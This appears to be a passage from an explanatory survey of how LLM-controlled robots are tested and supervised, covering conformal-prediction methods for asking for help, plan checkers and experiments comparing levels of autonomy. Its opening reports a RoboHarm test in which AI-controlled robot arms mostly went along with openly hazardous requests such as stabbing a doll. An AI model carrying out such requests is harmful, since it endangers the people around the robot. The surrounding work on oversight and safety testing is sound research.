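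Sometimes the instruction itself is dangerous. In RoboHarm, a test that Robocurve published in September 2026, three AI models controlled real robot arms and received openly hazardous requests, such as stabbing a baby doll. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. The headline *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) is hard to reconcile with this count, since 22 refusals are 7% of the trials. Human approval doesn't protect against such requests if the same person gives the order and approves the plan, but limits on tools, force and reach would still apply.

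None of these tests is large enough to show that a robot is safe around people. If a robot causes no dangerous events in 60 attempts, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a dangerous event.

### What simulated and text-only tests leave out

Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a gap between models' written answers and their actions, which is the clearest reason for caution about text-only tests. In a written scenario the model is told that there is a toddler and a knife, whereas a robot has to detect them with its camera. A model with excellent judgement about knives can still fail to see one.

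Simulations add visual input but may leave out time pressure. In a set of control tests that included a pinball game, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, paused the simulator between calls to the model to measure best-case performance, since many of the models would otherwise have failed simply by reacting too slowly. A real ball keeps moving while the model responds. When Claude Opus 4.7 controlled a robot dog, it struggled to nudge a beach ball back to the start, which Anthropic's human testers could do manually after some practice.

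Test scenes also tend to be simpler than real rooms. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added mirrors to an existing set of manipulation tasks without changing the goals or the scoring. Many of the robot models did worse, often because they mistook reflections for real objects. A shiny oven door could cause similar errors.

A robot can score well while ignoring the user's instruction if the scene allows only one task, such as picking up the only cup on a table. *RoboFollow* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) describes a test that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built to expose this, using scenes in which several tasks are possible. The kitchen counter with two bowls is such a scene, and a designer could not tell from a high score in one-bowl kitchens whether the robot will choose the correct bowl.

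### Automatic plan checkers

A program that catches planning errors could save a reviewer time. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) describes one that uses only text. A language model first translates the instruction into linear temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and in what order. It then checks each action in the plan in turn, alongside the neighbouring actions, and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or add a missing action before it. In a plan for making tea, for example, it should detect that no step puts tea in the cup.

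Grigorev and colleagues tested the checker on household plans written by a small language model and compared the results with reference plans. With Claude as the checker, ordering errors fell from 16.48 to 9.47 per plan, but missing actions barely changed, from 10.28 to 10.17. The missing actions are worse for safety because they included safety checks and preparatory steps. Removing the formal logic raised ordering errors only slightly, to 9.80.

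The scoring was harsh because it compared each plan with a reference position by position. One extra action at the start could make every later action count as out of order, and a sensible plan that differed from the reference also lost points. The planners were tiny by current standards, and no robot carried out the corrected plans. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many dangerous plans a current checker would let through.

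Verify2Act is stronger evidence because it ran its plans on a real arm, but the arm only moved blocks. In a harder simulated task, assembling nuts in a cluttered scene, only 61.8% of the plans accepted by Verify2Act's critic succeeded. On the real arm, each planning call took about 24 seconds with checking and 3.4 seconds without it, but the checking required no human time.

For tasks where a mistake would do little harm, a checker that has worked well on similar tasks could reasonably replace routine plan approval. A person would then review the plans it rejects and any plan that could hurt someone, even if the checker passes it. Before relying on the checker, a designer should plant errors in the plans and measure how many it catches, just as for a human reviewer. The planted errors should include misidentified objects, since a checker that reads only the plan cannot detect that a bowl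 is metal if the plan doesn't say so.

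## Tests of robots that decide when to ask for help

With help on request, the robot must decide when a person should step in. Its questions can prevent failures, but they waste people's attention when they aren't needed. Tests therefore need to report both how often the robot asks and how much more often it succeeds as a result.

Much of this research builds on KnowNo, the method that Ren and colleagues developed for the kitchen robot with the two bowls. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an earlier planner, SayCan, combined the language model's score for a skill with an estimate of whether the skill would work in the scene. KnowNo added a statistical rule for deciding when the scores are too uncertain to act on.

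### How KnowNo sets its threshold

KnowNo scores the planner's candidate steps as answers to a multiple-choice question. The model answers with a single letter because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. In simulated tests with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help in every trial when it scored whole sentences, compared with 79% of trials when it scored letters.

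A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that an option is right 80% of the time, so conformal prediction compares the scores with past cases where the right answer is known. The designer collects N calibration examples, each with a scene, an instruction and the correct option, and calculates a nonconformity score for each. This is 1 minus the score the model gave the correct option, so a high value means the model gave the correct option a low score.

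The designer then chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε, sorts the nonconformity scores from lowest to highest, and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is called q̂, and statisticians describe it as the k/N quantile of the scores. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. It acts if one option remains and asks if there are more.

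In an invented example with nine calibration cases and an acceptable failure rate of 20%, the model gives the correct options scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. The nonconformity scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90. Since k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, q̂ is the eighth value, 0.65, and the robot keeps options that score at least 0.35.

If the planner gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.38, both options remain and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.80 and the metal bowl 0.12, the robot correctly picks up the plastic bowl without asking. But if those last two scores are reversed, the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave, also without asking.

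Lowering the acceptable failure rate to 10% moves k to 9 and the threshold to 0.10. The robot now asks in all three cases, so the person can prevent the mistake but also has to answer a needless question. At 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine examples, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. A 95% success target needs at least 19 examples, and a 99.99% target needs at least 9,999.

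The method works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the nine examples, its nonconformity score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of falling within the first eight, in which case the correct option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, but a poor model needs more help to meet the same target.

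The 80% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, and an unlucky set of nine examples could give a much lower rate. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the threshold slightly more cautious, to be 99% confident of meeting the target with their particular set. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating as if the target were about 89%.

### Tasks with several steps

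A guarantee for each step would not be enough for a long task, because errors accumulate. The ranking argument also requires the steps to be separate random draws, which they are not, because the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later.

KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration example and gives it the lowest score that any of its correct steps received. If the correct steps scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task scores 0.4. The designer uses these task scores to set one threshold and applies it at every step. Whenever the lowest score passes the threshold, the other scores do too, so the correct option stays in the set throughout the task at the target rate. This method lowers the threshold, so the set keeps more options and the robot asks for help more often.

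When more than one option is acceptable, such as Coke and Pepsi for someone who asks for a cola, the calculation uses the acceptable option with the highest score. In a task with several steps, the guarantee then holds only if the person also picks that option. Ren and colleagues list the options in order of score and ask the person to choose the highest acceptable one. If Coke scored higher but the user picks Pepsi because they prefer it, the robot could end up in situations that the calibration did not cover.

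### How much the questions helped

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on three physical set-ups: a sorting arm, a mobile robot in a kitchen and a pair of arms that moved objects around a tabletop. The sorting arm put three toy food items on two plates according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were in the planner's prompt. The kitchen robot carried out single-step instructions. For these two set-ups, the table compares KnowNo with a robot that never asked for help and with a simpler rule that adds options, from the highest score down, until their total score passes a set value. The researchers tuned the simpler rule in simulation to get the same share of plans right as KnowNo.

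| Test | Method | Task success | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Sorting | Simpler rule | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen | Simpler rule | 75% | 81% | 81% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 76% | 67% | 67% |

In the kitchen, 67 questions per 100 trials led to 25 more successes, or one extra success for every 2.7 questions. If each sorting trial had three steps, one per item, the arm asked about 174 questions per 100 trials for 36 more successes, or one for every 4.8 questions.

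These help rates depend heavily on how ambiguous the instructions were, and the researchers deliberately made many instructions ambiguous. In simulation, with the same 85% target, KnowNo asked for help in 18% of trials when the instruction used an unusual word, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. It asked in 69% when the instruction left out a direction, as in "next to the green bowl", and the user had an unstated preference. The two-armed robot received only ambiguous instructions and asked for help 92% of the time. People who give clear instructions at home might therefore hear far fewer questions than the kitchen test suggests.

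The physical robots used PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023. Ren and colleagues also tested the planning with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured the options labelled D and E whatever they contained. It still got 87% of its plans right, but it needed help in 86% of trials. Both models were superseded long ago, but better models will remove only some of the questions. A current planner should have less trouble working out which bowl is safe in a microwave. But if someone says "put the Coke in the drawer" and there are two drawers, even an excellent model cannot tell which one they mean unless it has learned their habits.

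### Limits of the guarantee

The calibration guarantees only that the set of options includes the correct one at the chosen rate. To finish the task, the robot also needs a correct answer from the person, correct information about the scene and a skill that works.

Ren and colleagues assume that people answer the robot's questions faithfully, so the term for reviewer mistakes in the residual-error formula is zero. If people chose the wrong option in a tenth of the kitchen trials where the robot asked for help, up to seven more trials in every hundred would fail. The risk is probably greatest when the robot asks often and most of its questions seem trivial.

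KnowNo also cannot detect errors in the list of objects. In the sorting test, the object detector often had trouble telling apart dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting such items in the same scene. If a detector labelled the metal bowl as plastic, the planner could give that bowl a high score, and the robot would then not ask for help.

In the kitchen, when the robot had a correct plan but still failed, the cause was its skills, which worked only about 86% of the time. The robot had some help reaching even that rate. For hard tasks such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers scripted its movements and assumed that it knew where the objects were. In the sorting test, they put clear tape on some of the toys so that the suction gripper could lift them.

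The guarantee also requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. Ren and colleagues met this condition by generating both sets from the same list of scenes and instructions. They suggest that a home robot could collect calibration examples from its own users, who would tell it what they meant. That would take users' time, and moving the robot to a new home would break the condition.

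Most importantly for safety, conformal prediction limits how often the robot is wrong, but not how much harm its mistakes cause. With a target success rate of 85%, up to 15 tasks in 100 may go wrong. The guarantee would still hold if those 15 included every task that involved a metal bowl and a microwave, where a mistake could start a fire.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proposes a rule that weighs mistakes by their severity. The software estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. It then executes the instruction, asks about it or refuses it, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. In the main version, the penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one.

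Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. Carrying it out has an expected penalty of 20(1 − p), and asking has an expected penalty of p + 2(1 − p). Carrying it out has the lower expected penalty only if p is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the only doubt is whether the task is feasible, the penalty is 3 for a failed attempt and 1 for a question, so the robot needs to be only 67% sure that it can do the task. A designer can therefore make the robot more cautious about dangerous mistakes without making it ask about everything.

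Derner tested this rule in November 2026 on written instructions, without a physical robot. The test used three small language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4), each with and without a short reasoning step. On household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.83 when the models chose directly between executing, asking and refusing. Across all six set-ups, CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions and the models choosing directly carried out only one, so unsafe actions explain little of the difference in cost. CATWAY also carried out fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% compared with 92% when the models chose directly.

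A conformal rule adapted from KnowNo had a loss of 0.40 on the household instructions. In two new settings, a factory cell and a mobile robot, its loss was 0.053, compared with 0.052 for CATWAY, which is designed to weigh losses. The conformal rule worked about as well as CATWAY in this test, even though the conformal guarantee does not apply in a new setting.

KnowNo is also hard to use with many current proprietary models because it needs the probability of each answer, which they do not provide. Only one of Derner's six set-ups, Gemma 4 without reasoning, returned usable probabilities. A possible substitute is to ask the same question ten times and count the answers. However, all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration items, depending on the set-up, so the counts gave little information about which answers were doubtful.

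### Asking for help with movements

KnowNo decides whether to ask for help before the robot moves, so it cannot respond when a bowl slips from the gripper. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extended the method to movements that may fail. The robot arm put a cup in one of two bins or fitted a table leg into one of two holes. A movement model proposed ten possible motions, and a second model predicted what each would do. One of Google's Gemini models described the outcomes in words, and another scored the descriptions. A language model therefore decides which motion the arm performs, although the movement model is not a language model.

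The software adds "none of the above" to the options and uses conformal prediction to narrow them down. If one motion remains, the arm performs it. If several options remain, the robot treats the request as unclear and asks a question, such as which hole to use. If only "none of the above" remains, it treats the problem as a missing skill, asks a person to steer the arm, and uses the correction to improve later attempts.

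The model's raw scores for the motions were overconfident, so conformal prediction had to keep many options to meet its target, and the robot asked for help too often. Telling the model to reason step by step first made this worse, and under some methods the robot asked in nearly 100% of cases. Yuan and colleagues got better results by having the model list what the user might mean and then score the motions separately for each meaning.

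In the cup task, people had to intervene in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% under supervised autonomy, where a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its movement model disagreed. In the table-leg task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted each spoken question as one step, however long the answer took. For supervised autonomy, they counted only the steps in which the person intervened, not the time spent watching. The saving in attention compared with supervised autonomy is therefore probably larger than a drop from 6% to 5% suggests.

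A vision-language-action model is harder to score this way because it does not choose from a list. One such model, π0-FAST, writes each movement as a string of tokens, much as a chatbot writes a sentence, with a probability for each token. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses these probabilities to detect when the model needs help. For each token, it measures how widely the probability is spread across the alternatives and how unlikely the chosen token is. It also includes two estimates intended to separate ambiguity in the situation from gaps in the model's knowledge. A small neural network then takes the whole sequence as input and determines whether the robot should ask before carrying out the movement.

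Karli and colleagues trained the network on runs of a real arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as putting corn in a pot. They had labelled each step by whether the movement helped complete the task. For comparison, they used conformal prediction on a single uncertainty score for each movement, with a threshold meant to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. They also tested both methods after moving objects and adding unfamiliar ones.

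| Scenes | Method | Share of needed requests made | Share of requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | INSIGHT | 78% | 80% |
| Familiar | Conformal prediction | 82% | 32% |
| Changed | INSIGHT | 43% | 73% |
| Changed | Conformal prediction | 75% | 45% |

In familiar scenes, conformal prediction met its target, but about two thirds of its requests for help were unnecessary. It relies on a single score that doesn't show how uncertainty rises and falls within a movement, so it can only meet its target by requesting help more often. INSIGHT made nearly as many of the needed requests and far fewer unnecessary ones.

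In changed scenes, however, INSIGHT missed more than half of the steps where the robot needed help. A robot in a new home will constantly meet changed scenes, so the method that did better in the laboratory could be more dangerous in a home. INSIGHT also became less sensitive when Karli and colleagues trained it with labels that took less work to collect, which recorded only whether each whole run succeeded. It then made 19% of the needed requests in familiar scenes. The researchers compared the requests with their own labels of when help was needed, so these figures measure whether the robot asked at the right time, not how often a person could have rescued the task.

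*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, November 2026) measured the effect on task success. Its system, R2-VLA, gives a vision-language-action model a few relevant demonstrations as it works. A small added network predicts how far the model's next movement will be from what an expert would do. If the predicted difference is above a threshold, the expert supplies that movement.

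Liu and colleagues set the threshold by running whole tasks, trying ten thresholds on 200 calibration tasks each and counting the failures. A threshold passed if a robot whose true failure rate was at the acceptable limit would have less than a 0.5% chance of failing so few times. They used 0.5% because, with ten thresholds tested, it kept the overall chance of passing a bad one below 5%. For example, if the limit is 10%, a robot exactly at the limit would complete 50 tasks without a failure 0.52% of the time, so a threshold with no failures would need at least 51 tasks to pass. Among the thresholds that passed, they chose the one with the fewest requests for help.

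They tested the system in simulation on LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks. The table gives averages for π0-FAST with five ways of deciding when to ask for help.

| When the robot asks | Task success | Share of decisions with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the scene looks unlike the stored demonstrations | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When the probabilities for the next action are spread out | 70.2% | 59.1% |
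| R2-VLA | 72.0% | 49.0% |

When the expert took over half of the decisions at random (the random row), success rose by less than 3 percentage points. The same amount of help raised it by more than 9 points when R2-VLA chose when to ask. Part of R2-VLA's skill at choosing came from training the network on deliberately misleading demonstrations. Without those demonstrations, the robot asked for help in 61.7% of decisions and did slightly worse.

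R2-VLA also improved two other vision-language-action models by about 11 points each, with requests for help in 21% and 33% of decisions. It met its success target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, but the targets were only 35% to 80%. On the long tasks, π0-FAST needed help with 66% of decisions and still failed 57% of the time.

The expert in these tests was another trained model, which answers immediately and doesn't tire. A human expert would have to steer the arm, because the robot needs an actual movement, not a choice from a short list. With the robot asking for help at 49% of decisions, that person would be steering about half the time, which is closer to direct teleoperation than to help on request.

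Calibration would also take a lot of the expert's attention. Testing ten thresholds on 200 tasks each means 2,000 runs, and the expert has to be available for all of them. At one minute per run, that would take 33 hours on a physical robot. Liu and colleagues also recalibrate whenever they add the expert's corrections to the robot's stored demonstrations, because the additions change how the robot behaves. Increasing the number of calibration tasks from 50 to 400 did save some effort later, reducing requests for help from 55.1% to 45.9% of decisions with almost no change in success.

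### Predicting whether a person can help

A robot may be uncertain when a person cannot help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to account for this. The robot explores unfamiliar ground while an operator watches a map and can place a waypoint to guide it past an obstacle. The software predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with the operator's help. The robot tends to ask when the first prediction is low and the second is high.

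The training data came from 134 simulated missions, with added interventions modelled on those of novice and expert operators. Jiang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's choices according to the rewards they lead to. They rewarded exploring new ground and sending alerts that led to progress, and penalised alerts that achieved nothing. Because a stuck robot sometimes frees itself, they also checked whether the operator's help made a difference by replaying 40 moments in simulation with and without it. The robot explored an average of 7.7 square metres more with help.

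Twenty people then each supervised a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, on three ten-minute outdoor missions, while also checking its labels for objects it had detected. In one mission the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed a fixed rule, sending an alert if it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third it used the learned method.

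| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per mission | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned method, the robot explored 14% more ground than with the fixed rule and sent 37% fewer alerts. Participants reported the highest workload when there were no alerts, because they had to keep checking on the robot while doing their other task. This is evidence that well-timed requests can make robots easier to supervise as well as improve results. The study found no significant differences in trust, in how useful people found the two kinds of alert, or in how quickly the robot got moving again.

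Spot used laser scanning and conventional route planning, with no language model. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn when asking for help is worth an operator's time, but it does not test whether a language model's planning errors are as easy to predict. A stuck robot shows visible signs, such as standing still or covering the same ground twice, while a planner that has confidently chosen the metal bowl may show none.

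The participants were also mostly novices. The software could take recent interventions into account, but it did not keep learning from each person during the mission, so it could not gradually identify, for example, which operators were good at tight corners.

Jiang and colleagues' robot can only ask for help or carry on, so it tends to carry on when it predicts that the operator cannot help. For a robot exploring open ground, the usual harm is a few wasted minutes. A kitchen robot would also need the option to stop, which it should do if it is holding a metal bowl in front of a microwave and nobody can help.

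## Experiments that compare levels of autonomy with people

Researchers compared levels of automation long before robots used language models. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 such experiments and ranked systems by degree of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of one of the four stages of work that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, or takes over a later stage. More automation improved the joint performance of people and machine as long as the machine worked, and tended to reduce people's workload. When the machine failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and knew less about what was going on.

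These drawbacks were most likely to appear when the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. A robot makes that change when, instead of pointing out that one bowl is metal and leaving the choice to the cook, it chooses the bowl itself. Language models that plan also choose actions. If the older pattern holds for them, a robot's users will save effort when it works and cope badly when it fails, so an experiment needs to measure both.

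### Which levels researchers have studied

Wang and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of robots driven by language models and classed 46 as full autonomy, 37 as semi-autonomy and 3 as teleoperation. They gave each study a single label, so one that compared two levels would appear under only one. Because the review does not count direct comparisons, it shows what researchers have built but not which level worked better.

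Full autonomy is probably so common because many of these robots mainly talk. The review lists 39 studies with humanoid robots, often used for conversation, and only 7 about industrial manufacturing. An unsupervised robot that tells a child a dull story does little harm, and its success is weak evidence that a robot arm can safely handle knives unsupervised. Only 13 of the 86 studies measured workload or mental effort. Another 24 measured some form of safety, but the standard measure is a questionnaire about how safe people feel.

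### Collecting trash at three levels

*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), published after the review's search ended in August 2025, directly compared three levels of autonomy. In the experiment, 12 people and two robots cleared trash from a mock home. Fetch, which had an arm, picked things up, and Kachaka carried them in a clear box to a collection area. There were six items, and each run lasted up to 25 minutes.

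OpenAI's o3, a language model from April 2025, planned one action at a time. After each action it received only a signal for success or failure, and then it chose the next action. The three levels differed in what happened when something went wrong:

- Under direct teleoperation, the participant steered both robots throughout, using a mixed-reality headset for Fetch and a phone for Kachaka.
- Under help on request, the model could either retry a failed action or ask for help. If it asked, planning stopped while the participant steered the robot past the problem and then described in words what they had done. The model used this description to update its plan.
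- Under full autonomy, the model could only replan and try again.

Half of the items, such as a partly filled bottle, were easy to collect. The others were harder because empty bottles tended to tip over and the vision software often failed to recognise crumpled paper.

| Level | Items collected (of 6) | Easy items (of 3) | Hard items (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
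| Help on request | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Full autonomy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Teleoperation and help on request, the two levels with human involvement, both did significantly better than full autonomy. Participants collected 41% fewer items on average with help on request than with teleoperation, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.25), meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if the two levels were equally good. This does not show that they are equally good, because an experiment with 12 people could easily miss a real difference of that size. Results also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 2.2 items under teleoperation.

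The autonomous robots collected nothing because they got stuck in loops. In one kind of loop, Fetch kept looking for an item that its vision software could not find. In another, it dropped the item without detecting the drop and kept running the same search. A "failure" signal alone does not indicate whether an object is out of view, misidentified or on the floor, so trying again can look reasonable every time. Fetch sometimes grasped the easy items, but it often got stuck before the transport stage, and an item counted only once Kachaka had delivered it.

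Full autonomy scored zero, which makes it a weak baseline. A simple rule that made the robot give up on an item after several failed attempts might have raised the score. The experiment therefore shows that human help can improve the results of a robot that cannot recover by itself, but not how much it would help a robot with better recovery.

Human help also caused problems. In one run, Fetch asked for help with crumpled paper. The operator put the paper in the box, but then made the two robots collide while returning Fetch to its starting posture. After a collision, the researchers put both robots back in their starting positions while the clock kept running. Other participants responded to a request for help by typing instructions when the robot needed them to steer, and the instructions did not make their intent clear enough. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that these two problems explain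 the poor results on hard items. Such mistakes can add to the residual error rate, as a spoiled plan does.

Overall NASA-TLX workload did not differ significantly between the three levels (p = 0.064). Mental demand, physical demand and effort did differ, but not significantly between teleoperation and help on request. These differences probably came from full autonomy, where participants had nothing to do. Some participants said help on request was less tiring, and some complained of tired eyes after steering in the headset. The researchers did not report how often the robot asked for help or how long people spent steering, which would have measured the review burden more directly.

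Everyone did teleoperation first, then help on request, then full autonomy, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They practised for 30 minutes before the first session and 10 minutes before each of the others. By the time they answered the robot's requests, they had spent almost an hour steering it, so they may have been more skilled, more tired or both. The study also cannot separate the benefit of steering the robot past a problem from the benefit of telling the language model what had changed.

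### Drilling and fastening

In a construction experiment, the levels ranked in the opposite order. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-armed robot on a mock building façade. The robot's autonomy came from fixed rules, not a language model. Ten people who had never steered a robot in virtual reality tried three tasks: drilling a hole, placing a bracket and fastening a screw.

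Under teleoperation, the participant controlled the arms throughout. Under semi-autonomy, the participant and the robot each did some steps of every task. In drilling, for example, the participant chose the target, brought the drill close to it and withdrew the drill afterwards, while the robot aligned the drill and made the hole. The participant could take over at any time, so semi-autonomy combined teleoperation of some steps with supervised autonomy for others. Under full autonomy, the robot did the whole task with no operator.

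The table gives the success rate for 100 attempts at each task and level, followed by the average time of the successful attempts.

| Task | Direct teleoperation | Semi-autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53%, 93 seconds | 82%, 39 seconds | 96%, 15 seconds |
| Placing a bracket | 4%, 199 seconds | 81%, 74 seconds | 97%, 41 seconds |
| Fastening a screw | 3%, 231 seconds | 68%, 110 seconds | 93%, 58 seconds |

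Teleoperation was the weak baseline this time. For the bracket and the screw, the arm had to swing round to the far side of a concrete plate, which novices found very hard to do by hand. Experienced operators might have done much better. The conditions also favoured full autonomy, because the targets were known and the cameras were carefully calibrated.

Chen and colleagues then made drilling harder by changing the lighting, covering part of the target or moving objects through the scene. Full autonomy still did better under mild disturbances, such as covering a quarter of the target, with 91% success against 81% for semi-autonomy. When they covered three quarters of the target, full autonomy fell to 33% and semi-autonomy to 73%. With objects moving around the workspace, the figures were 42% and 74%. The participants could work out where the target was, correct the robot's position and try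 again, but the fixed program could not.

In good conditions, semi-autonomy succeeds 14 percentage points less often than full autonomy, but when something covers most of the target, it succeeds 40 points more often. If those were the only two conditions on a building site, semi-autonomy would produce more successful holes than full autonomy only if the target was mostly covered for more than about 26% of holes. It would also take up an operator's time on every hole. A robot that drilled alone in good conditions and switched to semi-autonomy in bad ones might do better than either, if it could tell the conditions apart before it damaged the wall.

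Another drilling test helps to show which steps went worse under human control. Chen and colleagues started with full autonomy and handed the five steps to participants one at a time. Success fell from 96% to 92% when people chose the target and to 88% when they also brought the drill close. It dropped to 72% when they took over fine alignment as well, and the average tilt of the hole rose from 3.0 to 12.2 degrees. In the main experiment, where participants also controlled three of the five steps but the robot kept fine alignment, success was 82% and the average tilt was 2.2 degrees. The two tests had somewhat different rules for recovering from mistakes, so alignment may not explain the whole gap. Still, the share of steps a person controls doesn't predict performance well unless one also knows which steps they are.

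Participants rated their workload for drilling at 61.7 out of 100 under teleoperation and 32.9 under semi-autonomy. Scores improved on all six parts of the questionnaire, including frustration and physical demand. Half of the participants used semi-autonomy first, so practice is a less likely explanation for the difference than in the trash experiment. The researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant or measure workload for the other two tasks.

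The robot also applied its limits on speed, force and reach to the participants' commands, and an emergency stop overrode all commands. Chen and colleagues recorded no unintended collisions. Such limits could be useful on a robot that asks for help, since the person who takes over may be out of practice or may not have been following what the robot was doing.

### Approving a plan for battery disassembly

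A person can also approve a robot's plan instead of steering it. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two robot arms that took apart components of an electric-car battery. Seven people with no experience of controlling robots typed what they wanted each arm to remove. The system then listed the parts in order, adding any that had to come off first, such as the screws on top of a battery cell. The participant checked the lists and pressed "Go".

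Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, generated the lists. It wrote six candidate plans and then, given different instructions, selected one that followed the rules. A simple program removed any object that the camera had not detected.

Participants confirmed that all 14 plans, two per participant, matched what they had wanted. They pressed "Go" after an average of 198 seconds, and their average workload score was 15 out of 100. For comparison, an expert who entered the coordinates of three parts by hand averaged 300 seconds over three runs.

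That comparison does not isolate the effect of plan approval, because the expert did a different job with a different interface and no participant tried any alternative. The low workload could reflect the simple screen and short session as much as the level of autonomy. A fairer test would have had the same novices build the plan from a menu, with and without the language model's suggestion.

The perfect score also calls for caution, because the participants who reviewed the plans were the ones who judged whether they were right. Any mistake they overlooked would have counted as a success. In a larger test without robot movements, Erdogan and colleagues gave the system 600 written requests about 200 real scenes, and only 82.4% of its complete plans were correct. At that rate, the chance of 14 correct plans in a row would be about 7%. The participants may have been lucky, made easier requests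 or missed an error.

In the same offline test, the system needed about 33 seconds per request. Even if it planned for the two arms one after the other, people would have spent more than two minutes of the 198 seconds looking at the scene, typing and checking. That much human time is acceptable for work that nobody has programmed in advance, but would be long for a robot that repeats the same two removals all day. The automatic checks processed only text, so they could not detect that a part was out of reach or that the arms would collide on the way to it. A separate motion planner handled collisions.

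### Changing the level during a task

A robot can switch between levels of autonomy. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested this in a computer game set in an office, where the participant and a simulated robot sorted books, filed documents and accepted deliveries. They needed each other because only the participant could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch labels for them. The robot followed written rules and did not use a language model.

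Fifty people took part, ten in each of five conditions, and each played three rounds of eight minutes. When the robot ran out of work or noticed something more urgent, its behaviour depended on the condition:

| Condition | What the robot did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Waited for commands | 206 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203 |
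| High | Acted and told the participant | 211 |
| Adaptive | Switched between these behaviours | 220 |

In the adaptive condition, the robot answered the doorbell by itself when the participant was not in a position to. If it was confident about the colour, it brought a label without asking, and otherwise it asked. The adaptive condition had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. Participants did accept significantly more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adaptive robots than with the other three.

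The game may partly explain the lack of a clear winner, because mistakes had minor consequences and people worked around them. When the highly autonomous robot brought a label of the wrong colour, for instance, most participants either corrected it or filed a document that matched the label. A kitchen robot's mistakes are not always so easy to work around.

In the low-autonomy condition, the robot asked 2,181 questions in 30 rounds, or about one every seven seconds, and participants responded to only 27% of them. Several said they missed messages because they were busy with their own work. They also had to move from the keyboard to the mouse to reply. KnowNo assumes that people answer faithfully, which cannot be relied on when a robot asks this often, so the robot needs a safe way to continue or stop without an answer.

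When the robot suggested actions instead, participants accepted 66% of its suggestions in the moderate condition. Some would have preferred it to answer the doorbell or sort books without asking. But they disliked being told to change what they were doing, even when the suggestion was sensible. One practical lesson is to let the robot decide about its own routine, low-risk work and interrupt only for decisions that need the person.

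People can also switch levels of autonomy themselves. In a navigation study at Delft University of Technology, people took back planning as the tasks grew harder. If users of other robots do the same, a robot will need the most attention on its hardest tasks, and a designer who measures the review burden only on easy tasks will underestimate it.

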